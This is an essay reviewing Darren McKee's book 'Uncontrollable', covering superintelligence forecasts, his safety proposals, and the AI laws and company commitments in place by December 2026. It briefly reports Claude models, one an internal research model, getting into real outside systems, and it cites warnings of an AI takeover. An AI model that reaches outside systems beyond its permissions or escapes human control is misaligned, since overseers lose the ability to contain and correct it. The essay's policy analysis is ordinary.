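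The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is closer to Irving. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. That standard is slightly more demanding than McKee's definition, and the date is three years earlier than his. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation was 2040.

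Some of the most alarming forecasts address both timing and danger. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them, which is the loss of control McKee warns about. "High risk" is not a specific probability, so Christiano could hold this view and still put the chance of a takeover by 2029 below 50%.

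These opinions can also change quickly. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, and the results in mathematics were a major reason he now expects it sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had earlier pushed his median for superintelligence back from 2027 to 2029, according to Luisa Rodriguez, partly because of a study suggesting that AI assistants were making experienced programmers slower.

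McKee's ten-year forecast will remain open until late 2033 unless ASI arrives first. For now it looks typical, because 2033 falls after the dates Irving and Patel give and before the medians of Ord and Erdil. The leading AI companies would consider it a little late. McCluskey described them in January 2025 as increasingly confident of having ASI within five years, and wondered whether they knew more than other experts or had been selected for optimism. The thirty-year date is later than any of these central estimates, though well within Ord's range. If Patel is right, a ten-year programme of preparation begun when *Uncontrollable* was published would finish about three years too late.

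## What did McKee want done, and how much of it exists now?

According to McCluskey's review, McKee proposes a moonshot programme to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". The programme would have to finish a few years before 2033, the earlier of McKee's two dates for ASI. In the book, McKee also asks for significant public funding for research on alignment and related problems. He told Writers N Authors that the people developing AI outnumber safety researchers 100 to 1.

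Most of his other measures would make companies more careful in the meantime. Audits and evaluations let outsiders look for faults that a company has missed or would rather not report. Licensing is stronger because a regulator can refuse a licence. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its models do. Transparency lets outsiders compare a company's safety promises with its conduct. Better security makes it harder for a criminal or a hostile government to steal a model and run it without safeguards.

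Compute governance means tracking or regulating the chips used to build advanced AI. It relies on chips being physical objects, which are easier to count than programs. McKee wants governments to know who has enough chips to build a frontier model, and what type they are. Labels on AI-generated content would help people spot fakes. He thinks transparency rules should cover every AI company, but that the most important rules for advanced AI are those that hold multi-billion-dollar firms accountable.

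McKee also looks for policies that could unite people who worry about extinction with people who worry about bias or privacy. He suggested to Clearer Thinking that each camp list 5 to 15 proposals and that the two work together on any that appear on both lists. One candidate is research into how AI systems reach their decisions, which would help with both sets of concerns.

McKee acknowledges that individuals have trouble changing much on their own. He thinks readers will probably achieve most by contacting their political representatives, though they can also tell friends what they have learned, donate, volunteer or look for work in AI safety. The book refers readers to 80,000 Hours for careers advice. In 2025, McCluskey warned that the organisation's reliability had become controversial, linking to a complaint about it advertising jobs at OpenAI.

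### Predicting what a model will do

McKee's most distinctive proposal is that companies should have to pass safety checks before training a model as well as before releasing it. A company would first assess, as far as it could, whether the planned model might be harmful. It would also record in detail what it expected the model to be able to do at given levels of training or computing power. He compares this to a scientist who registers a hypothesis before running a trial and so can't quietly change it afterwards.

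Suppose a company plans a model with five times the computing power of its last one and lists seven abilities it expects the model to have. If the list proves mostly right, the company has earned some trust. If the list is completely wrong, the company doesn't understand how powerful its models will be, and McKee thinks it should get less leeway to build them.

The assessment and the predictions would work better together than separately. A company could protect its record by predicting every dangerous ability it could think of, but that list would be a reason not to let it train the model. If it predicted nothing alarming to get permission, it would risk its record. The scheme would also need to penalize a company for abilities missing from its list, or the company could score perfectly by predicting only what it was sure of.

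McKee offered this as a partial answer to Greenberg's worry that a sudden jump in capability would make the old tests useless, and nobody would see AGI coming. Some abilities, such as image recognition, improve fairly smoothly. Others appear before anyone has thought to measure them, as when models that had learned to imitate internet text turned out to be able to do simple maths and write some code. McKee agreed, and added the example of models that learned mainly from English but could speak many languages.

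The scheme doesn't solve Greenberg's problem. Nobody can tell that a prediction was wrong until the model exists, so the penalty would restrict the company's next model rather than the one that caused the surprise. That is useful if the surprises start small, but it would do little about a single leap from ordinary ability to superintelligence.

Computing power is also a worse guide to capabilities than it may have seemed in 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. A company that based its predictions on computing power alone would therefore miss much of the improvement.

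Even so, McKee was right to want checks before training as well as before release. One of the Claude models that got into real outside systems in 2026 was an internal research model, so a check at release would have come too late.

### Laws and promises in December 2026

Governments and companies have adopted at least a weak version of most of McKee's proposals, but there is no evidence that the book caused this. AIGS Canada, the network McKee advised, claims some influence for its own 2023 and 2024 white papers. Tessari L'Allié (2025), in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, writes that Ottawa adopted their top recommendation, but this is the network's own account.

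| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public research funding | Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Spending on the scale of a moonshot |
| Audits and evaluations | Law: evaluations in the EU; yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028. Voluntary: White House accord, embedded evaluators | A US federal requirement |
| Licensing | Law: registration in New York | A regulator that can refuse permission to train |
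| Predictions before training | Law: notice to the EU of very large training runs | A duty to list expected abilities, and a penalty for being wrong |
| Liability | Law: EU product liability that covers software | A US federal liability law for AI |
| Transparency | Law: safety frameworks and incident reports in California, and in New York from January 2027 | A US federal requirement |
| Security | Law: general duties in the EU; disclosure in California | A detailed standard that companies must meet |
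| Compute governance | Law: US export licences for advanced chips | A record of who has enough chips inside the US |
| Labelling | Law: marks on AI-generated content in the EU | A US federal requirement |

The American laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer it covers, so bad publicity probably deters them more than the fine.

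Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the audits start in 2028. If Irving's forecast of two to three years is right, superintelligence could arrive at about the same time as the first audit reports.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers more of McKee's list. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training passes, or is going to pass, 10²⁵ computing operations. This notification is the closest requirement to McKee's check before training, but the company does not have to predict what the model will do. The Act also lets companies carry out the evaluations themselves.

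The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and disclosure of deepfakes. The July 2026 amendment postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was negligent.

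The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord leaves the companies to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding at the time.

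The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of the dates is a deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards exist, and each company sets its own standards.

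Two of the six companies have given outsiders more access. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to notice the sort of incident that Anthropic took months to find in its own records, but no law requires either company to keep giving them access.

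US chip rules do part of what McKee wanted from compute governance. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Officials must therefore consider who uses the chips as well as who owns them. But the rule is meant to hold back China, and the government won't learn from it that an American company is about to train something dangerous.

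President Biden's 2023 executive order, which McKee cited as a sign of progress, came closer. It required companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That threshold would have missed many models by now. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

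### Canada

Canada, McKee's own country, has done less. One witness told a House of Commons committee that there were no legally binding AI safety regulations to protect consumers or humanity. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada called it a good first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. That duty could reduce everyday harms, but it falls far short of a check on the training of frontier models.

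Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, has also promised a regulator with real powers, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*. The national strategy's main goal, however, is to get more people and businesses using AI, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Beyond the AI Arms Race*. The lawyer Cynthia Khoo complains that the strategy pays little attention to regulation and leaves individuals to protect themselves, according to Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). The 2024 federal budget had set aside C$50 million for an AI safety institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package.

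Solomon and his G7 counterparts have discussed setting up an international AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). McKee considers international cooperation essential. He cites as precedents the treaty banning landmines, the repair of the ozone layer and the partial success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and he hopes for similarly mixed success with AI. But he thinks it unjust for a few Western governments or corporations to set the rules for everyone else, and a G7 body would do little to change that.

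### Is this a moonshot?

McKee's policies remind McCluskey of the Department of Homeland Security or today's NASA, rather than the NASA of the 1960s. He expects them to make people "think 10% more carefully" and then mostly carry on as before. He points out that slowing the development of unsafe AI isn't quite the same as creating safe AI, and only the research funding seems to him closely connected to the latter.

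The laws passed since then mostly fit his description, because they require companies to write plans and report accidents but rarely to stop. They aren't a "moonshot", but they still have some value, because research takes years and an audit might prevent a disaster before the research produces results.

McCluskey also points out that Apollo employed rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise. Many people think they know how to make AI safe, but they disagree about which methods are most promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. The estimated 77% score for humans in the *TASTE* study suggests that the disagreement is large but not total. A government funding research can handle such disagreement by paying for several rival approaches, but it can't do that when it has to decide whether a finished system is safe.

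He is least impressed by labelling. A labelling law would expose many amateur deepfakes, but a misaligned ASI or a professional disinformation agency would ignore it. That is correct, but McKee also worries about ordinary misinformation, and labels may help with that.

McCluskey considers stronger liability one of the safer proposals, but he worries that if it slowed American companies significantly, countries with weaker legal systems might build the most powerful AI instead. Governments can reduce this problem by applying liability wherever a product is sold, as the EU does, so that a company can't escape it by moving its laboratory. This would not restrain a foreign army or a company that didn't need customers in those markets. Chip controls could slow some of these rivals. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access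 to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

McCluskey wishes he could call the book's chapter on solutions a serious flaw, but he thinks it describes the leading safety plans all too accurately.

### Safe innovation or a halt?

Other critics think McKee asks for too little. The forum post *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* notes that the book does not call for a shutdown, and favours a global moratorium on AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI progress altogether. By McKee's account, they would make it illegal to own more than eight advanced AI chips outside a monitoring regime, ban the publication of AI research, and bomb data centres if a country refused to comply.

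McKee found the limit of eight chips almost laughable, though he tried to keep an open mind. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how any of this would come about, including how companies and governments would respond, or what would stop voters from replacing a politician whose policies had wrecked the economy. He would rather find allies for five or ten measures that are more palatable and make progress in smaller steps. He admits that his own programme is also unlikely to succeed, but thinks it has a better chance than theirs.

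McKee's demand for detail is reasonable, but he should meet it himself. He doesn't explain how a government would check a company's claim to have built a safe ASI, and his moonshot can't succeed without such a check.

Events so far favour McKee on what governments will accept. Several have passed measures like his, and none has agreed to a halt. Even the podcaster Jim Rutt, a sympathetic listener, tentatively concluded that a proposed treaty was a mistake after discussing its terms with Soares. But a ban is no longer a fringe idea. In Canada, members of Parliament from several parties have backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI calling for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, the Team Human campaign demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

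Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that governments accept McKee's measures because those measures don't stop anyone. They claim that nothing short of a halt will work, not that a halt is likely. McKee says, fairly, that this isn't obviously correct, but he needs a stronger answer to show that his smaller steps would help.

McKee gave some of his reasoning in an online comment. He said he had thought it strategically better to argue for something desirable than against something, and that strong enough requirements for safe innovation might slow or restrict development anyway. The forum member had similarly written in 2023 that liability, recalls and evaluations could together amount to a de facto moratorium.

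This brings the two positions closer than their slogans suggest. If companies had to prove that a model was safe before training it, and nobody could, training would halt. But the companies would expect this and fight the requirement as hard as they would fight a ban, so McKee can't count on strict rules being much easier to pass. The strongest practical argument for his approach may be that some of its steps are useful either way. For example, nobody could enforce a limit of eight chips without first knowing who has chips.
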